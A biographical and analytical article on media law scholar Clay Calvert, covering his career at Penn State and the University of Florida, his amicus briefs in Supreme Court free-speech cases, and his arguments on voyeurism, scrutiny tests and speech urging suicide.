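# Clay Calvert: The Career and Work of a First Amendment Scholar

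## Education and the Penn State years, to 2009

Clay Calvert (born 1964) is an American media law scholar who studies the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press. Since 2023 he has written about how it applies to chatbots, social media and deepfakes (realistic images, videos or recordings, made or altered with AI or other digital tools, that show people saying or doing things they didn't). Laws that regulate AI speech must pass tests that judges developed for pamphlets, newspapers, television and video games, and Calvert had worked on those tests for more than 25 years before he turned to AI. The law professor David Hudson, in *Clay Calvert* (2017), ranks him among the country's most prolific First Amendment scholars, with more than 150 law review articles.

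### Education

Calvert earned a B.A. in communication from Stanford University in 1987 and a J.D. from the University of the Pacific's McGeorge School of Law in 1991. He then returned to Stanford and completed a Ph.D. in communication in 1996. According to *Clay Calvert*, his faculty profile at the University of Florida Levin College of Law, he earned the law degree "with Great Distinction" and is admitted to practice in California and before the US Supreme Court. Supreme Court admission allows a lawyer to file documents there, including friend-of-the-court briefs, which are written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case.

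Communication researchers study how messages affect audiences, using surveys, experiments and counts of what newspapers and broadcasts contain. This research becomes relevant to lawyers whenever a legislature cites harm to justify restricting a message, because a judge must then decide whether the evidence about audiences is good enough to support the law. Calvert wrote for years about violent entertainment, a clear example of this problem.

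### Posts at Penn State

Calvert joined Pennsylvania State University in 1996, the year he received his doctorate. Hachette Book Group's author page, *Clay Calvert*, which dates from his time as an assistant professor at Penn State, credits him with over twenty law journal articles in four years. In 2004 the Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication, the main American body for journalism teachers, gave him its Krieghbaum award for teaching, research and public service by a scholar under 40. By January 2009 he had written more than 100 research articles and held the John & Ann Curley Professorship of First Amendment Studies, according to the University of Florida's announcement of his move there, *UF names nationally acclaimed professor its eminent scholar in mass communication* (2009).

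By 2000, Calvert was also co-director of the Pennsylvania Center for the First Amendment. Robert D. Richards, a lawyer and former radio journalist on the Penn State faculty, founded the center in February 1992 to make citizens more aware of their First Amendment freedoms. Richards, too, later held the Curley professorship.

Calvert was for a time interim dean of the Schreyer Honors College, Penn State's honors program, according to the ScienceWriters speaker biography *Clay Calvert*. His term came before August 2006. Christian Brady became dean that month and stayed for almost ten years, according to Onward State's *Schreyer Honors College Dean Christian Brady To Step Down* (2016). Calvert left for Florida well before Brady's deanship ended.

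### The work with Robert Richards

Robert D. Richards's CV at Penn State lists more than forty law journal articles that he and Calvert wrote together between 1999 and 2011, along with dozens of newspaper op-eds. They wrote about obscenity prosecutions, libel, student speech and video games. Many of the articles are long interviews with people involved in disputes, including Larry Flynt, the publisher of *Hustler*, and his lawyer; Nadine Strossen, then president of the American Civil Liberties Union; the federal judge Alex Kozinski; and an FBI agent who inspected the age records of adult film companies. Such interviews are unusual in law reviews, where authors mostly work from judicial opinions, and they owe something to journalism and communication research.

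Their articles on video games illustrate how strict scrutiny, the main First Amendment test, works. In the early 2000s several states and cities tried to stop shops from selling violent games to minors. Such laws are content-based because they restrict speech for its subject or message, unlike a limit on the volume of all loudspeakers after ten at night. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling government interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which requires that no equally effective measure would restrict less speech.

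California enacted such a law in October 2005, with fines for selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18. That month Calvert and Richards published two op-eds against it, one headlined "Governor's Video-Image Law Is Unconstitutional." The Supreme Court agreed in 2011, by seven votes to two, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The majority held that strict scrutiny applied because games are speech and American law has no tradition of specially restricting children's access to violent stories. California then had to identify an actual problem, and it offered psychological studies. The justices found that these showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, and that children who watched cartoons showed similar effects. The law was also not narrowly tailored, because it left violent books, films and cartoons alone and the industry already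 had a rating system that parents could use.

Calvert and Richards's 2005 forecast was sound but not daring, since federal appeals courts had already ruled against similar ordinances in Indianapolis and St. Louis County. They complained that politicians kept passing the laws anyway, and they called one of their 2005 articles "Precedent Be Damned – It's All About Good Politics & Sensational Soundbites."

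Calvert and Richards examined counterspeech, the traditional practice of answering false or harmful speech with more speech instead of a ban, in "Counterspeech 2000: A New Look at the Old Remedy for 'Bad' Speech" (BYU Law Review, 2000). The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that where there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence." Freedom Forum's *'More Speech, Not Enforced Silence'* follows the doctrine through later Supreme Court cases, including *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Court threw out the conviction of a man who had lied about receiving a military medal. Justice Anthony Kennedy suggested there that the government could put a database of medal winners online so that anyone could check such a claim. His suggestion ties counterspeech to narrow tailoring,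 because a ban restricts more speech than it needs to if counterspeech would cure the harm.

Richards and Calvert conceded that counterspeech is "not always a perfect remedy" but asked individuals and courts to consider it seriously. The First Amendment Encyclopedia lists the main objections. Some groups have far less power than others, and critical race theorists contend that minorities often cannot enter the marketplace of ideas to respond. Other critics argue that hate speech and pornography cause harm that no reply can undo. Attention is also limited, so a correction may never reach the people who heard the original. These objections are stronger against relying on counterspeech alone than against the claim that a judge should ask whether it would work before upholding a ban.

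Brandeis's remedy requires time to answer, and the incitement test applies when there isn't any. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), government may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. The Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a rally in Ohio, because the state's statute punished the mere advocacy of violence. Under this test, a speaker can go to prison for telling an angry crowd to storm the building in front of it, but not for writing that violence will someday be justified.

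Public schools have more room to restrict speech. Under *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), officials may act against student speech that they reasonably expect to substantially disrupt the school. Calvert and Richards wrote about this standard almost every year. In "Columbine Fallout," published in the *Boston University Law Review* in 2003, they discussed the lasting effects of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado on students' free expression.

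In libel law they sometimes sided against a newspaper. Richard Jewell was the security guard who found a bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. Newspapers reported that the FBI suspected him of planting it. After the authorities cleared him, he sued *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. In 2001 a Georgia appeals court held that he was a public figure. That classification can decide a libel case, because a public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness.

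Calvert and Richards called the ruling "a Pyrrhic press victory" in a paper that won a top faculty award at the journalism educators' 2002 convention. They argued that the court was wrong about Jewell and that its decision harmed journalism. The court had relied partly on the interviews Jewell gave after the bombing, and a witness who knows that talking to the press may weaken a later libel claim has a reason not to talk to reporters. Calvert and Richards later interviewed Jewell and his lawyer, L. Lin Wood, for the *McGeorge Law Review*.

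### *Voyeur Nation*

Most of the joint work defends speakers against restriction. In his own book, *Voyeur Nation* (2000, reissued in 2009), Calvert is much less comfortable with what the First Amendment had come to protect.

The book grew out of Calvert's article *The Voyeurism Value in First Amendment Jurisprudence* (1999). Scholars usually give three reasons for protecting speech, which *Nonconsensual Pornography and the First Amendment* (2015) lists as creating a marketplace of ideas, making participatory democracy possible and promoting individual autonomy. Calvert proposed that a fourth, which he named the voyeurism value, was emerging in practice. People increasingly invoked the First Amendment to protect their ability to look into places normally closed to them, and to see and hear the most intimate details of other people's lives without legal consequences. He offered the voyeurism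 value as an explanation of where the law was heading, and in the book he argued that this direction was bad.

Calvert calls this activity mediated voyeurism, which he defines as consuming, through the mass media and the internet, revealing images of and information about other people's apparently real and unguarded lives. It is often done for entertainment, and it frequently harms privacy and public discussion. The word "apparently" means that the definition includes staged material that looks real. The definition also covers police ride-along programs such as *Cops*, confessional talk shows such as *Jerry Springer*, and websites on which people broadcast their bedrooms around the clock, so it is not mainly about sex. The book came out in the year that *Survivor* and *Big Brother* reached American television.

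Calvert grants that sensationalism and the pleasure of watching others are old, but he argues that legal, social, political and technological forces were now encouraging both. Small cameras and the web made it cheap to record people and distribute the footage, and courts were willing to protect much of it as news. In his review of *Voyeur Nation*, Ralph Berenger of the American University in Cairo picks out two more causes from the book. Viewers get something they want from voyeuristic programs (an explanation communication scholars call "uses and gratifications"), and many participants will trade their privacy for a few minutes of fame.

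Later survey work supports the part of this account about viewers. In *The Guilty Pleasure of Watching Like Big Brother*, a University of Pennsylvania study, respondents reported how often they watched 18 network reality programs and answered questions about their voyeuristic tendencies. The more voyeuristic respondents watched more, and their habit of using television to satisfy that interest accounted for the link. Because the survey was conducted at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the law or the new cameras had made anyone more voyeuristic, which is the book's larger claim.

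Calvert's deepest objection to voyeurism is that it does little for democracy. The usual defense of free speech assumes citizens who argue with one another, but a voyeur only watches. If courts protect watching for its own sake, they stretch the First Amendment to cover something that may displace discussion that supports self-government.

By Berenger's account, Calvert balances privacy against the press by limiting the public's right to know to the conduct of officials. The right does not extend to a neighbor's bedroom, which people may want to peep into but do not need to see. This distinction may also explain how he could write the book and, in 1999, join Richards in defending Larry Flynt, who had offered money for evidence of public officials' sexual affairs.

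Berenger found the argument important and provocative but the ending weak. He thought Calvert built a strong case for regulating broadcasts that violate privacy and then "wimps out" by leaving media companies to rewrite their own codes of conduct. That is a fair description of the book, but a statute against voyeuristic television would be content-based and would face strict scrutiny. The government would also struggle to show whose privacy it was protecting, since many of the people on screen had agreed to be there. Self-regulation is less demanding for the industry and avoids both problems. Carl Sessions Stepp also wrote about the book in the American journalism press, in *Playing at Peeping Tom* (2001), and writers on media still borrow its title. The researcher Maja Golf Papez used it to explain the appeal of videos that expose unfaithful partners, according to the University of Florida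 College of Journalism and Communications in *Clay Calvert's Book "Voyeur Nation" is Quoted in Viral Tik Tok Cheater Video Story*.

Calvert was more willing to accept government action when the person on camera had not consented. He and Justin Brown wrote about secret filming in *Video Voyeurism, Privacy, and the Internet* (2000). His *Revisiting the Voyeurism Value in the First Amendment* (2003) surveys five areas where privacy and voyeurism had come into conflict since his first article. One was the dispute over the autopsy photographs of Dale Earnhardt, the racing driver who died in February 2001. Reporters wanted access to such pictures to learn what had caused a death, and opponents wanted to keep them private.

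Calvert also studied hidden cameras and found that old statutes did not fit the new equipment. Many eavesdropping laws covered sound recordings but not silent video. In July 2003 a New Jersey appeals court vacated the conviction of a man who had hidden a camera in his own bathroom to see two female guests naked. The statute punished anyone who "peers into" a dwelling, which the judges took to mean looking in from outside. They left the legislature to close the gap.

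Calvert found mostly inconsistency across the five areas and said two concepts needed fixing. The first was newsworthiness, because a privacy claim can succeed if an image is not news but usually fails if the publisher can call it newsworthy. The second was the habit of tying privacy to place, which left women with little protection against men who photographed up their skirts in public. He wanted courts and legislatures to reconsider where people can reasonably expect privacy.

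## Directing the First Amendment Project at the University of Florida, 2010 to 2022

Calvert moved to the University of Florida in the fall of 2009 as Brechner Eminent Scholar in Mass Communication, a chair in the College of Journalism and Communications. After co-directing a First Amendment center with Richards at Penn State, he directed the First Amendment Project at Florida on his own and used it to present his arguments to judges as well as law review readers.

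### The Project and the chair

The Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project began as the Marion Brechner Citizen Access Project, which Bill Chamberlin, who held the Brechner chair before Calvert, started in 1999 to rate and compare laws on public access around the country. In March 2010 the college renamed it and extended its work to all areas of free expression, according to the University of Florida's *UF transforms Citizens Access Project into First Amendment watchdog* (2010). Calvert gave speech in public schools, libel on the internet and the censorship of violent video games as examples of its new subjects.

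The Project's name comes from a Florida broadcasting family. Joseph Brechner, an Orlando television executive, had helped found the college's Brechner Center, which works on freedom of information. His widow, Marion, supported the new Project, and Calvert said in 2010 that without her "none of this would be possible." In a court filing, the Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project (2017) described itself as endowed.

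As director, Calvert filed friend-of-the-court briefs, wrote scholarly articles and op-eds, answered reporters' questions, and offered testimony to legislatures that wanted it. The University of Florida's *Marion Brechner First Amendment Project Recognized for Advocacy Work* reported that the *Columbia Journalism Review* had put the Project on a list of ten overlooked press groups that deserved support after Donald Trump's election. Calvert hoped the public benefited most from the work, so he thought academic articles and briefs were not enough.

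Calvert also taught undergraduate and graduate courses in media law and coordinated the college's joint program in law and communication, according to his HuffPost biography. He held a joint appointment as professor of law at the Levin College of Law. In spring 2011 he returned to McGeorge, his old law school in Sacramento, as a visiting professor and taught two sections of constitutional law, covering equal protection, substantive due process and freedom of expression. At the time, the Supreme Court was deciding a case about a California law he had opposed for more than five years.

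### Violent video games: *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

California's 2005 law banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. A district court had blocked it, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had agreed. According to Oyez (2010), the appeals judges held that violent games were not obscene and that California had no compelling interest in preventing the psychological harm it blamed on them. They also held that even if the state had such an interest, the law was not tailored narrowly enough.

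California's strongest argument compared violent games to sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court had let states keep sexual material from minors even when adults had a right to buy it. California modeled its law on that rule. The law applied to games in which a player could kill, maim or sexually assault a human figure, if the game appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and had no serious value for minors. If the justices accepted the comparison, violent games sold to children would fall outside normal First Amendment protection, and the law would not have to survive strict scrutiny.

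The Project filed its brief on the industry's side in September 2010, with Calvert as counsel. The docket on Certpool's *Edmund G. Brown, Jr., Governor of California, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants* lists 26 more friend-of-the-court briefs after it, from groups as different as Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund. In one of them, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2010) cited Calvert's articles on media violence.

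In June 2011 the Court struck the law down. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion rejected the analogy with sexual material. The law firm newsletter *High Court Upholds the Ideals of the First Amendment* (2011) explains that the First Amendment does not protect a few well-defined classes of speech, such as obscenity, but legislatures cannot add new ones, such as violent speech. California therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, and the studies it offered came mainly from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few other researchers. The Media Coalition, whose members included the trade groups that sued, quotes Scalia's remark that every court to consider these studies had rejected them. He also held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence of harm counted against the law. Calvert returned to this demand for proof in his later writing.

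The Court voted seven to two against the law, but only four justices joined Scalia's opinion. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law because it did not define violent games clearly enough, and he left room for a better-drafted one. He suspected that playing a violent game "just might be very different" from reading a book or watching a film, as quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the founding generation would not have recognized a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

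Justice Stephen Breyer, the other dissenter, thought that the law passed strict scrutiny. He asked what sense it made to forbid selling a 13-year-old a magazine with a picture of a nude woman while protecting the sale of a game in which the same child binds, gags, tortures and kills her. He identified a real oddity, but his objection applies at least as much to the rule on sexual material. Scalia answered that there was no tradition of restricting violent material like the one for sexual material.

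The outcome matched Calvert's position, but there is no sign that his brief led to it. The National Law Review traces the majority's reasoning to a friend-of-the-court brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### Threats on Facebook: *Elonis v. United States*

The First Amendment does not protect true threats, which are statements that seriously express an intention to commit violence against a person or group. Before 2015, most courts asked only whether a reasonable person would take the words as a threat, while a minority also required proof that the speaker meant them as one. The Heritage Foundation's *True Threats and the Limits of First Amendment Protection* points out that under the majority rule someone could go to prison for a joke that other people misread.

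Anthony Elonis began posting violent verses on Facebook after his wife left him. Some were about killing her, and in one he imagined slitting the throat of an FBI agent who had visited him. He testified that Eminem had partly inspired the posts. The judge instructed the jury to apply the reasonable-person standard. The jury convicted him under a federal law against transmitting threats, and an appeals court affirmed.

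The University of Florida's *Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project files brief with Supreme Court* (2014) announced a brief urging the Court to hear the case. In the announcement, Calvert called true threats "a contentious and muddled area of law." The Court's most recent decision on threats had involved a burning cross, and it had never considered threats made on social media or in rap.

Once the Court agreed to hear the case, the Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project (2014) filed a second brief, this one supporting Elonis, with Calvert as counsel of record. Two rap scholars, Erik Nielson of the University of Richmond and Charis Kubrin of the University of California, Irvine, joined the brief, and most of its 24 pages are about music. Rap belongs to a tradition of African American verbal contests that prize exaggeration and double meaning. When a rapper in a battle says that an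 opponent "just got body-bagged," he means that the opponent lost. Rappers also stay in character offstage. Rick Ross, who presents himself as a hardened criminal, once worked as a corrections officer.

The brief also addresses how listeners' assumptions about a genre affect their interpretation of its lyrics. In a 1999 experiment, the social psychologist Carrie Fried gave two groups the same violent lyrics and told one that they came from a country song and the other that they came from a rap song. The rap group found the lyrics significantly more threatening. Jurors who dislike or don't know rap could make the same mistake. A speaker would also have to guess, before posting, how much a hypothetical reasonable person knows about rap. Calvert and his co-signers therefore asked the Court to require proof that the speaker intended to threaten, under both the statute and the First Amendment.

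This argument is good for musicians but weaker for Elonis, who was writing about real people in his life. Still, the brief only had to show that a jury should decide what he meant, not that he was innocent. A more serious problem is that the victim of a threat may live in fear whatever the speaker meant, so a rule about intent leaves some frightening speech unpunished.

In June 2015 the Court reversed the conviction. Roberts wrote for seven justices that the statute required more than negligence, and that a purpose to threaten, or knowledge that others would see the message as a threat, was enough. He did not decide whether recklessness was also enough, and he did not reach the First Amendment. The Court therefore granted half of what was sought in the brief, on statutory grounds that did not depend on the history of rap. Alito, writing separately, used the comparison with music against Elonis.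 He wrote that listeners are unlikely to hear a recorded or performed song as a real threat, but that a post aimed at a particular victim is different.

Despite Elonis's victory, the appeals court upheld his conviction again in 2016, because it found that any jury would have concluded that he knew how his posts would come across. The Supreme Court answered the constitutional question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). It held that the First Amendment requires proof about the speaker's state of mind but that recklessness is enough, which is less protection than Calvert had requested.

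### Retaliatory arrest: *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach*

Fane Lozman lived in a floating house in the marina of Riviera Beach, Florida, and fought the city's plan to redevelop the marina. At a council meeting in 2006, he began to talk about the arrests of former county officials, and a councilmember had him arrested when he refused to stop. Lozman sued, claiming the city was punishing him for his criticism. The Supreme Court had to decide whether he could win even though the police had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe he was committing an offense.

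Lisa Soronen, who directed the State and Local Legal Center, said the center had argued in its brief for the other side that probable cause should end such a lawsuit. That rule would protect officers who make quick decisions from having to defend their motives at trial. But local laws forbid so many minor acts that officials who want to silence a critic can often find a valid ground for arrest.

In December 2017, Calvert and Frank LoMonte, the director of the Brechner Center, filed a brief supporting Lozman. They asked the Court to use the test from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a case about a teacher who lost his job. Under that test, a plaintiff must first show that he engaged in protected speech, that the speech was a motivating factor in what the government did to him, and that he suffered harm. The burden then shifts to the government, which wins if it proves that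 it would have done the same thing without the speech. Probable cause would still count as evidence at this stage, but it would not decide the case.

Their best point compared arrests with statutes. If Riviera Beach had passed an ordinance against criticizing the council, a court would have applied strict scrutiny and almost certainly struck it down. They argued that it would be strange for the city to escape more easily because it sent a police officer instead. They also warned that the ruling would affect journalists and ordinary people with smartphones who are arrested for filming police.

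Lozman won 8–1 in June 2018, on a narrow ground. According to Justia's *Lozman v. Riviera Beach* (2018), his case was far from a typical retaliatory arrest because he alleged an official city policy of retaliation, not an officer's on-the-spot decision. He still had to prove that the policy existed. The Court applied the *Mt. Healthy* test to facts like his, as Calvert and LoMonte had asked, but declined to decide whether probable cause would defeat other claims. The brief the Court cited on a central point was for the Institute for Free Speech, according to Cahill (2018), the law firm that wrote it.

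A year later, in *Nieves v. Bartlett*, the Court decided the question it had left open, mostly against Calvert's position. Probable cause now generally defeats a retaliatory arrest claim against an individual officer. The main exception is for people who can show that police usually don't arrest others for the same conduct, such as jaywalking.

### Other courts and other speakers

The University of Florida's *First Amendment Publications* also lists briefs that the Project filed or joined in lower courts. The Project worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida and medical societies against a state law that limited what doctors could ask patients about guns. They wanted the federal appeals court in Atlanta to apply strict scrutiny. In 2017 the court struck down most of the law, finding that those parts failed even a less demanding test.

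In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman*, the Project asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to a New York law on credit card prices. Merchants could offer a discount for cash but could not describe the same price difference as a surcharge for using a card. Calvert objected that the law also hurt customers, who lost information that would help them decide how to pay. His objection relied on the right to receive speech, a First Amendment interest that listeners and readers have apart from the speaker's. The Court took the case and held in 2017 that the law regulated speech, but left a lower court to decide whether the law was valid.

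In 2016 Calvert and 17 other journalism scholars filed a brief against David Daleiden, an anti-abortion activist who had secretly recorded meetings of the National Abortion Federation and invoked press freedom in his defense. They supported a judge's finding that Daleiden had not followed the accepted, ethical practices of investigative journalism.

### The textbook, the press and the honors

Calvert's most widely used book is probably *Mass Media Law*, an undergraduate textbook that the university calls the market leader. He co-wrote the 19th edition with Don R. Pember. By the 20th edition, in 2018, his co-authors were Dan Kozlowski and Derigan Silver, according to his profile at The Conversation. The book had reached its 22nd edition by 2022, and McGraw-Hill published a later version by Calvert, Kozlowski and Silver as the 2026 release.

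More than 200 stories in mainstream publications cited Calvert between 2012 and 2022, according to the University of Florida's *First Amendment Scholar Clay Calvert to Leave UFCJC*. From 2015 he also wrote op-eds for CNN.com, *Time*, *Newsweek* and other outlets. In June 2020 he commented on his own university's decision to withdraw an offer of admission after a racist remark (University of Florida, *Clay Calvert Comments on UF's Decision to Rescind Admission After Racist Remark*, 2020), and he published a law review article on such decisions the same year.

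In 2017 Calvert received a University of Florida Research Foundation Professorship. In April 2021 he became the university's Teacher/Scholar of the Year for 2020–21. According to the Levin College of Law, this is the university's oldest and most prestigious faculty award, and nobody from the journalism college or the law school had won it before. It led to a Southeastern Conference Faculty Achievement Award in 2022, when he was one of 14 winners.

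### Departure

The college announced that Calvert would leave at the end of 2022, after 13 years, and gave no reason. According to his expert profile at the University of Florida Levin College of Law, his joint appointment ended in January 2023, while Hudson writes that he retired in 2022. Both dates fit if his last day fell at the turn of the year. He is now professor emeritus and holds the Brechner title as emeritus.

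In March 2023, months after he left, Calvert explained in the *Tampa Bay Times* what tenure does and does not mean in Florida, where legislators were considering one of several state bills to increase oversight of tenured professors or abolish tenure. The next month, he called for stronger protection of academic freedom in public university classrooms in an article for *The Hill*.

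## What his law review articles argued, 2010 to 2022

In his law review articles, Calvert could criticize the Supreme Court's existing tests, which he had to work within when he wrote briefs. The University of Florida Levin College of Law credits him with more than 30 articles in flagship law reviews since 2010 and more than 40 in specialty and peer-reviewed journals. A friend-of-the-court brief on true threats cited two articles he had co-written, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Clay Calvert Articles Cited in Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2019).

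### How judges choose a test

A judge in a First Amendment case first chooses how demanding a test to use, then applies it to the law. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest and a law that doesn't restrict much more speech than the interest requires. Under rational basis review, it needs little more than a sensible reason. Most content-based laws fail strict scrutiny and almost every law passes rational basis review, so the choice of test often decides the case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *First Amendment Balancing* compares the procedure to a flow chart in which the judge decides whether the law regulates speech or conduct, whether it is content-based, and whether the government can satisfy the test that follows.

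*Is Everything a Full-Blown First Amendment Case After Becerra and Janus?* (2019) examined two five-to-four Supreme Court decisions from 2018. In *Becerra*, California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. In *Janus*, Illinois had let public-sector unions collect fees from workers who refused to join. The majority treated both as compelled-speech cases and ruled against the states. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her *Janus* dissent that the First Amendment was meant to protect democratic government, not to let judges override "workaday economic and regulatory policy."

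Calvert concluded that the two rulings had deepened the Court's division over when a law that affects speech deserves heightened review. Nearly every regulation requires someone to say something, even if only on a warning label, so judges who applied a demanding test to all of them would end up supervising ordinary economic policy. But without any such test, a legislature could force people to carry its messages by presenting the requirement as regulation.

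*Escaping Doctrinal Lockboxes in First Amendment Jurisprudence* (2020) examines two Supreme Court decisions that limit how lower courts can treat new kinds of speech. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the justices struck down a federal law against depictions of animal cruelty, which Congress had aimed at videos of people crushing small animals. The decision made it extremely difficult to add to the short list of types of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) involved an Arizona town that had stricter rules for signs directing people to church services than for political signs. The justices held that a law that is content-based on its face is normally subject to strict scrutiny, even if the government had no hostile motive. After these decisions, a lower court faced with a new and harmful kind of speech can't easily declare it unprotected or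 apply a less demanding test.

Calvert examined laws against revenge pornography (publishing sexual images of people without their consent) and conversion therapy (counseling meant to change a patient's sexual orientation). He thought both kinds of speech contributed little to democratic self-government or the search for truth. Some courts evidently agreed, because they had found inventive ways to avoid strict scrutiny. In 2019, for instance, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld that state's revenge pornography law under intermediate scrutiny, treating it as a content-neutral privacy rule even though it covers only sexual images.

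Calvert objected that fixed categories push judges into this sort of maneuver. A judge who dislikes the result that a category requires will look for another category and leave the real reasons for the decision out of the opinion. He wanted lower courts to adopt the approach of Justice Stephen Breyer, who asked whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its benefits. A judge using this approach considers which First Amendment values the law damages and how badly, how important the government's goal is, and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it. Breyer had argued for it in 2019 in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, a dispute over whether a clothing brand could register the trademark "FUCT."

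Under this method, the same revenge pornography statute could be valid against a man who posts pictures of his former girlfriend but invalid against a newspaper that prints a picture to document a senator's misconduct. In *Curing the First Amendment Scrutiny Muddle Through a Breyer-Based Blend Up?* (2020), Calvert proposed keeping the categories but supplementing them with a modified form of Breyer's approach, so that they would no longer determine the test automatically. He offered a similar alternative for compelled speech in *Selecting Scrutiny in Compelled-Speech Cases Involving Non-Commercial Expression* (2020).

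The Supreme Court had already stated the main objection in *Stevens*, where it denied that protection for speech depends on "an ad hoc balancing of relative social costs and benefits." *Minnesota's Criminalization of Assisted Suicide* opens with that passage. Judges who weigh the value of speech may undervalue what they dislike, and speakers can't know in advance what the judges will decide. *Content Under Pressure* (2022) explains that the rule against content-based laws also serves robust debate, which depends on letting people choose their topics as well as their opinions.

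One reply, found in Calvert's account of the workarounds, is that judges are already balancing and might as well do it openly. This is persuasive for revenge pornography but less so for political speech, where unpopular speakers benefit most from a rigid rule. Calvert also hoped that lower courts would "boldly embrace" Breyer's method, giving the Supreme Court an occasion to reconsider *Reed* and perhaps *Stevens*, but those courts have to follow both decisions until the justices change them.

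Other scholars doubt the premise. In *Equal Speech Protection*, Procaccini (2022) calls the ranking of high-value and low-value speech a "doctrinal fiction" and argues that the Court in fact gives different types of speech comparable and fairly moderate protection. If so, the categories are less rigid than Calvert thought. *Qualified Absolutism Categorical Balancing and New Categories* cites *Lockboxes* alongside the Court's leading obscenity case. The justices softened *Reed* slightly in a 2022 case about billboards, but Breyer retired that year without winning a majority for his method.

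### The Michelle Carter case

Conrad Roy, who was 18 and had been treated for depression, killed himself in his truck in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17. Newman (2024) recounts in *Speech and Suicide* that Carter spent the week before his death pressing him to go through with it and complained when he changed his mind. They were on the phone for 47 minutes the night he died, and she did not call the police. She later told a friend that Roy had become frightened and got out of the truck, and that she had ordered him back in.

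Massachusetts had no specific law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter. That crime requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death, but not intent to kill. A judge convicted her. He found that her messages and calls, together with her failure to act, had overpowered Roy's will to live, according to Justia's page on *Commonwealth v. Carter*. She served 11 months of a 15-month sentence.

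The state's highest court affirmed Carter's conviction in February 2019. In *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter*, Justice Kafker (2019) recalled the court's earlier ruling that there was probable cause to find her words coercive. The court applied the First Amendment exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), where a union had picketed an ice company to make it join an illegal restraint of trade. A robber's demand for money is a simpler example, because the words are part of a theft. The exception was harder to apply to Carter because her words were nearly the whole crime. If a state can call speech manslaughter and then deny it protection because it is integral to manslaughter, the exception has no obvious limit.

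In *The First Amendment and Speech Urging Suicide* (2019), Calvert called this standard "elastic" and argued that courts should instead apply the incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, even when the charge is involuntary manslaughter. Carter's conduct meets some elements of that test more clearly than others.

The intent element would change most for the prosecution, which would have to prove that Carter meant Roy to die, not merely that she was reckless. The message to her friend was good evidence of that. Lexipol's *Commonwealth v. Carter, 115 N.E.3d 559 (Mass. 2019)* quotes Carter's explanation that she "couldn't have him live the way he was living anymore."

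Imminence separates the phone call from most of the texts. When Carter argued for suicide days in advance, Roy had time to reconsider or talk to someone else. Once he was standing outside the truck, he had minutes, and nobody else was there to answer her. Verdict's *When Should Encouraging Suicide Be a Crime?* (2017) makes a similar distinction. Carter could express an abstract view about whether her boyfriend should die, which others could remedy by arguing against it, but immediacy could take her words outside the First Amendment. Likelihood is easier to show, because she knew about his depression and that he had already begun.

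Of the incitement test's requirements, lawless action fits Carter's case worst. Suicide is not a crime in Massachusetts, and Newman finds only two states that still classify it as one, with no prosecutions in either. Read literally, the test would protect Carter completely, because she urged Roy to do something legal. To extend the test as Calvert proposes, courts would have to treat suicide as if it were lawless action. That would be hard to justify in some cases. *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (Dorf on Law, 2014) points out that anyone who thinks doctors may sometimes help a patient die must also accept that explaining how to do it is sometimes protected speech.

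The test also assumes that the listener is free to refuse, but the Massachusetts judges thought Carter had overcome Roy's will. And it does not cover her failure to get help, which was not speech but was part of the reason for her conviction.

Calvert conceded that Carter might have lost under his test too. He was more concerned about later defendants whose intent is less clear, such as someone who says something cruel in an argument without believing the other person will act on it. A recklessness standard could send that person to prison. But his test would also protect someone who wore a victim down over several months and stayed silent on the last day, even though those months of pressure may be just as dangerous as a final phone call.

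The best objection is that Carter did more than advocate. Courts treat facilitation, or helping someone commit a crime, separately from incitement. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports a ruling on Ali al-Timimi, who urged a group of men, days after the September 11 attacks, to leave the United States and fight abroad. The judges found his words too indefinite and too far from any crime to be incitement, but noted that the state can punish a speaker who gives someone the means to commit a crime. Carter had researched methods and passed on what she found, so a court could treat her as a helper without applying the incitement test.

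But facilitation also requires intent to further an offense, and Roy was not committing one. The objection therefore does not answer Calvert's main point, that Massachusetts imprisoned someone for her words without having to prove what she meant by them. Other legal writers also think the court applied the *Giboney* exception too broadly, including some who believe a carefully written statute against encouraging suicide would be constitutional.

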